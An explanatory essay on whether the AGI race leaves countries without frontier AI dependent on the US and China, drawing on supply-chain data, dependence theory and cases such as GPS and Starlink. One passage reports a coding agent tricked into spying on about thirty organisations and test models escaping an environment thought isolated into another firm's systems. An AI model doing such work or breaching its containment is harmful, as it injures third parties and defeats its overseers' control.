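# Whether the race to artificial general intelligence makes countries that cannot build it dependent on those that can

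## Which countries build the most capable AI, and which only use it

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People almost everywhere else can use it, mostly over the internet, as long as the company that owns the system and that company's government allow it. Several of these companies are trying to build AI that could do most of the intellectual work humans do. If one of them succeeds, hospitals, banks and armies in other countries may come to rely on a technology that their own governments can neither build nor control. Politicians and researchers disagree about how likely that is and what those countries could do to avoid it.

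### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses a slightly less demanding definition: AI that matches or beats humans at most economically useful cognitive work. It thinks such AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many heads of AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if they are right, superintelligence could be three to five years away, though other researchers are more sceptical.

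A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the list changes every few months. At the start of December 2026, the leading ones are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all American. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI rated the first two about equal. Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

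Lawmakers prefer a fixed threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53 sets one at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Nvidia's H100 chip, the field's usual unit of measurement, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 30,000 H100s three months. "Compute" is the general word for the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

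A finished model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes them as the learned parameters that determine how the model behaves. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends requests and gets answers back. It can also publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough chips can download and run without the developer. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Of these, 45 were released through an API, and open weights with no restrictions on use were the next most common arrangement. A government that wants to cut off foreign users can order a company to close an API, but it cannot recall a file that people abroad have already copied.

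### Why people call it a race

The companies have a commercial reason to hurry because a lead is hard to defend. A Google memo leaked in 2023 said that the leading labs had no "moat", meaning nothing that stops a rival from overtaking them. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) see this as a cause of the enduring race to have the world's leading model. They link the stream of slightly better releases to the companies' need to raise money for training.

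Governments have their own reasons to pursue AGI. The Centre for Future Generations argues that a country that deploys it successfully might automate a lot of work, speed up its science and gain militarily. Segal adds that if AI can improve AI, followers may fall too far behind ever to catch up, in which case coming second could be worth very little.

This is still a conjecture, but it has shaped American policy. In late 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece, collects the official statements that followed. The coordinator of the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order that November compared the task to the original Manhattan Project. In September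 2026 President Trump told a reporter, "Whoever wins AI wins."

Not everyone accepts the metaphor of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the race as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, and warns that acting on it could end with humanity losing control of AI. The narrative is hard to dislodge because each side can point to the other. Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?* sums up the reasoning as America being unable to slow down because China might get ahead, and vice versa. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, calls the contest an "infinite game" with no finish line. Whether he is right matters to countries outside the race, because a finish could fix their position permanently, whereas without one their gap with the leaders may widen or narrow from year to year.

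### The supply chain, from minerals to applications

Almost no country could build AI entirely on its own, according to Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), because the supply chain crosses many borders and has chokepoints at several layers. A chokepoint is a stage controlled by so few suppliers that they can halt the rest of the chain.

The AI supply chain starts with minerals and electricity. China refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium, a metal used in some chips. Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain pact with 24 signatories, is partly a defence against China using its control of such minerals to apply pressure. Electricity is more widely available, but AI needs a lot of it. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about New York state's peak demand. That gives energy-rich countries an opening. *The Two Empires of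 AI*, by Tugendhat and Ahlberg, says the Gulf states have the energy and capital for frontier AI but lack the small pool of people who can build it.

American firms are strong in chipmaking equipment but depend on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists optics, measuring equipment, wafers and other materials among the things American technology companies need from Europe, Japan and South Korea. The US government still has some control over foreign suppliers, because its export rules cover certain equipment they make with American technology.

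Most AI chips are designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025. South Korea is a leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

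Most of these chips end up in the data centres of hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies. By Epoch AI's count, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

Industry produces over 90 per cent of notable AI models, and a few firms stand out. In 2025, OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

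The last layer, applications, is the most open. A bank in Nairobi or a factory in Nagoya can build a useful product on someone else's model. Brookings thinks countries such as Japan and South Korea have their best opening here, in robotics and industrial AI, but China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024. An application that runs on a foreign model stops working when the model does, unless its makers can switch to another.

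No country controls the whole AI supply chain, and Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as vulnerable as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain. Several other countries hold indispensable pieces of the lower layers, but hardly any hold much of the two layers that deliver finished AI to users, data centres and models.

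### How concentrated it is

A common statistic is that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski use it, and *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, gives a similar figure for supercomputing capacity. The 90 per cent statistic matches Epoch AI's May 2025 count of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips that work together). Epoch AI's newer figures, published in October 2026 and based on customs records, are somewhat lower.

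| Measure | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GPU cluster performance, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Share of AI compute, by where chips ended up | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | Stanford HAI, Brookings |

The first two rows measure different things, so the drop from 90 to 82 per cent does not show that the rest of the world is catching up. Counting by location also favours other countries, since an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt counts as German. China's share is also smaller when compute is counted by ownership. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI. That figure leaves out smuggled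 chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates make up roughly a third of China's total compute.

The model counts also need care, because a notable model need not be a frontier model. Epoch AI, which compiles the list by hand, includes models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or are widely cited. South Korea ranked third for 2025 with five models, behind the United States and China, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain had one each. A later count, which Brookings takes from South Korea's science ministry, raises the 2025 totals to 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. The order is the same, and Brookings judges that the Korean models are still not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

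Recorded AI funding in the United States is 23 times that in China, but the Chinese figure excludes much of what the state directs into AI, so the true ratio must be smaller. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in the performance rankings that Stanford HAI follows, which also suggests a smaller funding gap. China has stayed close with far fewer chips. No third country has done the same, and American hyperscalers' capital spending, which Brookings expects to pass $700 billion in 2026, makes it harder for others to try.

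### Producer states, middle powers and the rest

On this evidence, two states are producer states, meaning they host developers of frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski call all the others "dependent states", to varying degrees. "Non-producer state" is a safer term, because whether these states are dependent is the question in dispute.

Some countries fall between the two groups. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train their own general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that both companies fall below the 10^26 compute threshold. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, but Google has owned it since 2014. Tugendhat and Ahlberg argue that sovereignty over the London laboratory lies in Mountain View, California, where Google is based, and point out that American export controls would apply to its work in a crisis.

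Commentators usually call the richer non-producer states middle powers, a term with no agreed definition. Scholars of international relations have defined it by military and material strength, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions, and how a country's diplomats describe it. Writers on AI tend to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea; ECFR leaves out the Gulf states and adds Australia, Britain and Canada. Schwab and colleagues include any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but matters as a market or a rule-maker, including Kenya and Nigeria. For questions of dependence, it makes sense to limit the term to non-producer states with an advanced or large economy, such as Japan, Germany, India or Canada, because money and market size determine much of what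 a government can attempt.

Small and poor states make up the remainder and get little attention in most of the literature. Segal doubts that control over their own AI is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers, let alone developing economies. He adds that weak states are vulnerable to companies as well as governments, since an AI firm could cut one off in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Even basic facts are scarce because cloud companies treat the number and location of their chips as confidential. A 2024 study reported by TIME therefore counted the regions where those companies offered AI chips instead.

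### Who raised the alarm

In January 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "the global race of our lives". He said some countries would make breakthroughs and export them while others would end up buying them, and he asked whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker" (UK government, *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025). A blunter version, that most countries will have AI "done to them", has no identifiable author, and Starmer's question is the closest dated wording from a head of government.

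A year later the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known statement of the wider worry at the World Economic Forum in Davos. His speech, which the Forum published in January 2026 as *Davos 2026*, is mostly about trade, finance and supply chains, which he said great powers had begun to use as weapons. Carney said that a country negotiating alone with a hegemon accepts what it is offered, which he called "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". He argued that middle powers therefore had to act together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He mentioned AI only twice, in a list of investments and when he said that Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers".

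Others soon made AI the main subject. In February ECFR applied Carney's argument to AI and called for a club of AI middle powers. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) described the fear in Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia of becoming a source of data, a testing ground or a customer for surveillance tools. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argued that countries without frontier AI might permanently lose the ability to compete in markets and politics.

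The worry about dependence became more concrete in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. That month Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Tom Reed in an interview that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years. In September world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed their appeal in *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, and asked for practical measures. In October *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) set out four scenarios for middle powers.

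These writers have different fears. Leicht sees the danger as economic first, since a country with nothing to offer the AI powers has little recourse if one of them wants its land or a military base. Brookings expects a good deal of dependence to continue even if middle powers cooperate, and wants to keep it from turning into subordination.

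## What dependence means, and how it differs from being affected without a say

Every country relies on others for something, so using foreign AI is not alarming in itself. A country is dependent when ending the relationship would hurt it badly and the supplier much less, which is an old idea in the study of trade. People often also use "dependence" for a separate complaint, that a few companies and governments make decisions about AI whose effects everyone else has to live with.

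### The unequal cost of separation

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. Germany bought a large share of what countries such as Bulgaria exported, but each of them made up only a small share of German trade. If trade had stopped, they would have needed new customers for many of their exports, while Germany would have lost little. Hirschman called this power the influence effect, and it exists even if the stronger country never stops trading. He also described a supply effect, in which a government uses trade to stockpile resources and steer business towards reliable partners. Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in countries that hoard rare earths and try to make their own chips.

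In *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) judge how much a country depends on a transaction by how much harm losing it would do. A country that imports all its oil depends far more on a steady supply than a country that spends the same amount on foreign furs and perfume depends on those. Trade volume and the number of people who use a foreign chatbot are therefore both poor measures of dependence.

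Keohane and Nye's main distinction is between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much an outside change harms a country before it alters its policies, and vulnerability is how much harm remains after it has done what it can to adjust. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one of them can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. A more sensitive country can also be less vulnerable. In one of Keohane and Nye's illustrations, the country that an oil shock hurts most at first soon removes almost all of the harm by changing its policies, while two countries that were hurt less at first cannot.

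Suppose a national health service runs on an American model, and losing it overnight costs £10 billion in the first year. If the hospitals can move to an open-weight model that does the job slightly worse, the lasting cost might be £1 billion a year. The country was very sensitive to the loss but not very vulnerable to it. If no other model can do the work, the country is also very vulnerable, and may lose most of the £10 billion again every year. The claim that the race to AGI creates lasting dependence is about vulnerability, but reports of a cut-off usually describe the first days or weeks, so they are mainly evidence of sensitivity.

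How much the supplier would lose if the relationship changed also matters. Keohane and Nye argue that the less dependent side has a source of power in bargaining, because it would lose less by carrying out a threat to change the relationship. They see pure dependence, in which only one side would lose, as rare, with most relationships falling between that and perfect balance.

A country depends on a producer state to the extent that losing access to the producer's AI would be costly even after the country had adjusted, and would cost the country more than it cost the producer. It makes sense to measure each cost as a share of the economy that bears it. A loss of $1 billion is roughly 2 per cent of Estonia's annual output and almost nothing to the United States.

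### Power over the hubs of a network

Hirschman and, for the most part, Keohane and Nye wrote about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. Their main example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Other American and European banks worried about becoming dependent on that system, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative. Each bank that joined made the network more useful to the others, and by 2016 it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. The network that banks had built to avoid depending on one bank gave governments a single point at which they could watch or block international payments.

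Farrell and Newman call the watching the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. They call the blocking the chokepoint effect. To use either, a state needs physical or legal control of the hub, and laws and agencies suited to the purpose. The United States and its allies have both for SWIFT when they act together. American law also reaches many of the internet's hubs, and the US government can make companies hand over information, but Farrell and Newman found that it lacked the domestic institutions to have other states cut off from the network.

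Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. Before June 2026, AI resembled the internet case. The US government had authority over the developers, but foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export that needed a licence. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models treated such use as an export that needed one. Monitoring is also possible, because API requests to a model go to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs.

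The analogy with SWIFT is weaker here because an AI model is easier to leave. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, so it cannot easily leave on its own. A hospital gains little from other hospitals using the same model, and it can switch as soon as it finds another that is good enough. There are few frontier developers mainly because building a model is expensive. The leverage of the developers' governments therefore depends heavily on how good the alternatives are.

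Theorists disagree about how long such positions last. Keohane and Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman argue that important networks have become more centralised and resist change in the short to medium term. These views can be reconciled, since a government that uses its position gives others a reason to leave. The Strategist's *Power and interdependence in the Trump era* argues that even countries that cannot leave American networks soon have a growing incentive to do so eventually. Whether that incentive is enough depends on whether they have an alternative.

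### Reliance, mutual dependence and subordination

Three relationships are easy to confuse with dependence. One is ordinary reliance, which means using something foreign that the user could replace without serious difficulty or expense. A newspaper that translates articles with an American model relies on it in this way if several other models would work nearly as well.

Dependence is mutual when a break would seriously harm both sides, as it would for the United States and the countries that make its chips and chipmaking equipment. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) treat control over AI as a matter of degree and say that each country has to choose which dependencies to accept. That is sensible advice, but a country has much more choice if its suppliers also need something from it.

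A government is subordinate when it regularly shapes its policies to suit the supplier. It can be dependent without being subordinate, because it may still refuse a demand and accept the consequences. The distinction matters because, as Keohane and Nye argue, an advantage in resources seldom produces equivalent control over outcomes, since much of it is lost in bargaining.

Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes a case of dependence without obvious subordination. India bought Rafale fighter jets from France, which withheld the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic-warfare equipment, so India needs French permission to make substantial changes to the jets, including fitting its own weapons. France would be subordinating India if it used this control to steer Indian foreign policy, but Gupta does not suggest that it has.

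### GPS and Europe's decision to build Galileo

Satellite navigation is a useful test of the definition because Europe saw itself as dependent, spent two decades trying to reduce that dependence and recorded the cost. In the 1990s the American GPS dominated the market, and Russia's GLONASS was the only other global system. Until May 2000 the United States made the public GPS signal less accurate for national security. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said civilians would be able to fix their positions up to ten times more accurately.

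By then the EU was already planning an alternative. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) warned that safety-critical navigation was out of Europe's control and that a near-monopolist could raise its charges. It added that Europe might be unable to develop a replacement quickly, which is a worry about vulnerability in Keohane and Nye's sense. The Commission had first explored a joint system with the United States, provided Europe got firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in controlling it. The United States was willing to cooperate on technical matters but would not share control, mainly for military reasons. Europe decided to build its own system only after failing to get a say in a shared one.

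It is harder to establish how much Europe stood to lose. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* cites an estimate that 6 to 7 per cent of European GDP depended on satellite navigation. That figure covers activity that used the signals, much of which would have continued without them. ESA says many ship and aircraft crews would have found it "inconvenient and difficult" to return to older methods. It still gives European independence as the main reason for Galileo.

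The US government did not welcome the EU's plan for Galileo. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers about its consequences for NATO operations (AFP, *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts*, 2001). That same month the French president, Jacques Chirac, complained about low European spending on space and warned that the EU could be reduced to a "vassal" (Agence Europe, 2001). Transport ministers approved Galileo the following March. Günter Hein, who represented Germany in several of the project's study groups, thinks many of the official arguments for it were exaggerated, though in *Inside Galileo* he accepts two of them, ending the GPS monopoly and keeping Europe competitive in high technology. He also recalls that many European military establishments thought Galileo's encrypted service unnecessary because they already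 had access to GPS through their alliance with the United States.

The Commission had expected to pay between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports that EU auditors later put the total at about $11 billion, with completion due in 2021, 13 years late. This cost of adjustment was several times the estimate, but small for an economy of Europe's size.

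On this evidence, Europe was dependent on GPS in 1999, even without a cut-off. It could not have replaced the service for many years, while the United States provided the basic signal for free and had little to lose by withdrawing it. The American government later said in *Selective Availability* that it had no intention of ever degrading the public signal in this way again, and that in 2007 it decided to buy satellites without the feature. But it also said in *Frequently Asked Questions* that its military was developing ways to deny GPS in particular regions. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies will pay for duplicate systems because no assurance of access is fully credible. They think the problem is worse with AI because private companies also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

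Galileo is a less encouraging example for escaping dependence on AI. Europe could tolerate Galileo's 13-year delay because GPS kept working in the meantime and satellite positioning was still useful when Galileo was ready. A frontier AI model that arrived even two years late would already have been overtaken by newer models.

### Starlink off Crimea

Ukraine had no such time to adjust in 2022. Gupta describes how Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. The drones were using Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Musk had decided not to activate it in that area.

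Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk gave a more dramatic version, in which Musk had a working connection switched off during the attack. Isaacson soon corrected this, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had refused their request to enable it. The correction matters less for judging dependence than for judging Musk, since declining to extend a service is not the same as sabotaging an operation. In both versions, a Ukrainian attack needed the consent of a foreign businessman whom Ukraine could not compel.

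Vulnerability therefore depends on how long a user has to find an alternative. Given a few years, Ukraine might have found other ways to guide its drones, but it had no alternative that night. An air-defence unit that loses its AI model is more vulnerable than a tax office that loses the same model, because the tax office can catch up later.

Either the company or its government may decide to withhold a service. Planet Labs, an American satellite-imaging firm, said in 2026 that it would hold back images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. Gupta adds that withholding can be partial and hard to prove. A provider could slow its responses, quietly make a model less accurate or offer only an older version. The US government similarly degraded the GPS signal in the 1990s, but it did so openly and for everyone.

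### Being affected without a say

A country could end its dependence on foreign AI tomorrow by banning it. Hackers could still use AI against its power grid, and foreign armies could still use it to plan a war. Its exporters would compete with firms that had better tools. If a developer somewhere lost control of a very powerful system, the ban would not protect the country.

Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into spying on roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, although only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Organisations could be targets whether or not they were Anthropic customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a test environment it had thought was isolated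 had reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's precautions and deny that the models "went rogue". Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test.

Anton Leicht said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that most countries without frontier models can expect, by default, to take on all the risks of AI while getting very few of the benefits. Dependence has more to do with the benefits, because it concerns what a country would lose without the technology. Being affected without a say has more to do with the risks. It means that decisions about AI in another country have serious consequences for a population whose government has no recognised way to influence those decisions.

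Dependence and being affected without a say can occur separately, and they call for different remedies. A good substitute for a foreign AI system makes a country less dependent, but it does not stop anyone else from building something dangerous. A binding right to be consulted about dangerous projects would give the country a say, but its hospitals might still have only one AI supplier.

The all-affected principle in political philosophy holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin points out that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who gets to vote, so the outcome cannot determine who should vote. He concludes that the electorate must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody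 in the world a vote on everything. Since that is impractical, he considers alternatives such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

Few people would defend applying the principle literally, which would give every government a vote on every model release. It is easier to accept that outsiders have a stronger claim to some influence when the possible harm to them is greater and harder to undo. This influence could take the form of early warning, consultation, agreed limits or a veto, though a veto would give them far more power than early warning.

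In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, without any check that the weaker party can rely on. This explains what may be wrong with dependence even when it causes no harm. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could stop being kind at any time. Similarly, a country is dominated by a neighbour that can shut off its water at will, even if the neighbour never does, whereas smoke drifting over the border affects the country without dominating it.

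In 2026, Australia's Lowy Institute published a similar argument about AGI, that even a benevolent hegemon would leave every other country's sovereignty conditional. It added that AI companies have to obey the laws of their own countries, whereas no higher authority enforces the rules between states. By Pettit's standard, other countries would need some means of holding a producer state to any promise of good behaviour.

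### A hypothetical flaw in the internet's encryption

In a report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, Anthropic says an early version of its strongest model found serious security holes in all the main operating systems and browsers without human help. Suppose an American company testing an unreleased model finds mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It first tells the US government, which briefs Britain. The company then announces the discovery without naming the algorithms or explaining its method. Newer encryption methods are unaffected, so everyone has something to switch to.

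Governments would then be in different positions. The United States could start to protect its most sensitive networks before the announcement. Britain could check that the discovery was real and find out which algorithms it concerned. Any government without a briefing would have only the public statement to work from, so it could tell its banks and ministries to change their encryption, but not which systems to fix first.

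Britain would have early information, which is very valuable in a security emergency. But that is much less than a say, because no foreign government would have helped decide whether to run the research, whom to tell or when to publish. Britain would also get the details through Washington, so its access would depend on good relations with the United States.

There would be strong reasons to handle the discovery this way. Security researchers routinely tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public, and naming the algorithms would help attackers. A secret shared with nearly 200 governments would probably not stay secret for long. These reasons support telling only a small group, but they don't settle who should be in it. A standing arrangement could, for instance, give trusted national cyber agencies the same confidential warning on the same day.

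The harm might be limited at first, if most countries only had to replace their encryption sooner than planned. But if someone could exploit the weaknesses in practice, whoever had the method first might be able to read messages that other governments believed were private. A country that used no foreign AI would be just as exposed.

### Whether the complaint is new

Powerful states have always affected other countries without their consent. In August 1971 the United States changed the rules of the international monetary system because it found them too costly. Britain was under similar pressure but could not change them. Countries without nuclear weapons have lived for decades with the possibility of a war they could not prevent. Keohane and Nye say that interdependence always restricts autonomy. If every restriction without consent were an injustice, almost all foreign policy would be unjust,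 and AI would need no special treatment.

The usual reply is that AI's effects may be much larger and impossible to reverse. Governments could adapt to a new monetary system, and Europe could build its own satellites. But governments might have no second chance if they lost control of a superintelligent system, or if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule all the others combined. The complaint is not entirely new, since a large nuclear war would also be irreversible. The nuclear case also shows that states sometimes accept special rules for an exceptional danger, including treaties and inspections.

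The reply is convincing if such outcomes are reasonably likely, which is a question for forecasting rather than political philosophy. Most of the effects that the AI of 2026 has on outsiders are familiar, such as espionage and lost business. The case for giving other countries a say becomes stronger as the systems become more capable, and there is a practical reason to settle it early, because a state that already had a decisive advantage would have little need to agree to anything.

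### The argument in five premises

The claim that the race to AGI makes other countries dependent can be set out as an argument:

1. Non-producer states cannot build frontier AI themselves.
2. The substitutes they can get, such as open-weight models, are not good enough.
3. Producer states can withhold access to frontier AI, and in some circumstances they would.
4. Going without frontier AI is very costly.
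5. Non-producer states have nothing of equal weight to withhold in return.

Therefore, non-producer states are dependent on producer states.

If all five premises are true, a country that cannot build AGI could lose something it badly needs, with no way to replace it or respond in kind. The dependence will last only if the premises stay true for years. They may hold for some countries and not others, since Japan has more money and more to bargain with than Kenya.

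If premise 1 is false, a country can pay to end its dependence, as Europe did with Galileo. The question is then whether it can bear the price and the delay. If only a group of countries together could afford this, each member would depend on its partners instead, which may or may not be an improvement.

If premise 2 is false, a cut-off causes disruption and then a modest lasting loss, so countries are sensitive to it but not very vulnerable. The source of the substitute matters, because a model that a country has already downloaded is hard to take away, whereas switching from an American subscription to a Chinese one only changes the supplier. Leicht describes any plan short of building a frontier model as a bet, for example that cheaper models will be good enough or that followers will keep up. Most such plans are therefore bets that premise 2 is false.

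Premise 3 can fail in two ways. If producers cannot withhold the technology because copies are widely available, users do not depend on them. If producers could withhold it but never would, users are safe in practice, and only Pettit's objection that their safety depends on someone else's goodwill remains. A non-producer would also need to know that this goodwill will last through changes of government, which is hard to establish in advance.

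If premise 4 is false, frontier AI is more like imported perfume than imported oil, because countries would use it widely but could do without it. Countries might be able to do without today's models but not later ones, so evidence from 2026 cannot settle whether the premise holds for AGI.

If premise 5 is false, the two sides depend on each other and have to bargain. Each side's outside option, meaning what it would have without a deal, then largely determines the result. Producers could still be the stronger side, but they would have a reason to keep supplying the other side.

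The complaint about having no say needs a separate argument, because it can hold even if most of these premises are false. A country with an excellent substitute, or even a frontier model of its own, would still be exposed to what other developers build. If premise 5 were false, the country would have some leverage to demand a say. Premise 4 matters less to this complaint, because a model that added little to a country's economy could still be very useful to someone attacking that country.

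## Whether other countries could build frontier AI themselves

The first premise is that non-producer states cannot build frontier AI themselves. Nobody forbids them to try, and much of the method is public, but they lack enough chips, money and experienced staff, and the amounts needed grow every year. Many countries could train a decent model once, but the premise is about keeping up with the leaders for several years, which is far harder.

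### What a frontier model costs

Published training costs usually include only the final run, the computation that produces the finished model's weights. Before that, developers also pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total research spending on compute at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed that spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs of their released models would have cost at market prices for chips, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

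OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only 10 per cent of it went on final training runs. The share was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, whose budgets were around $200 million or less. At these shares, a country that budgeted only for the final run would need four to ten times its budget. A follower might need less because it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

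*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4, while energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost. It also found that training costs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the increase at 3.5 times a year. The amount of computation used in training grows faster than the cost, at five times a year, but a dollar buys about 49 per cent more chip performance each year.

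A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If this growth continued, training costs would rise roughly 12-fold in that time, so a data centre that a government sized for this year's best model would be far too small by the time it opened.

Company accounts give a better idea of what staying at the frontier costs. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in this spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

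Some of that money pays for serving customers, which a national project could largely avoid at first. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That is a rate of about $12 billion a year.

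A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, by Epoch AI's estimate, and servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of owning it. Electricity is cheap by comparison, but a country has to have enough of it. Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 gigawatts, about what all the world's AI data centres draw now, would take 25 per cent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. Each could still host a few one-gigawatt sites. That would be too little power to rival the whole American industry, but probably enough for a single frontier laboratory.

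### What national programmes have built

Governments have started many projects under the label "sovereign AI". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks them in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). To be included, a project must fund infrastructure, models or data, and the government behind it must have put real resources into it and treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. The index leaves out the United States and China, private ventures without state backing, and contracts that only buy access to a commercial model. The minimum public contribution is only $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data, so the number of projects is a poor guide to capability.

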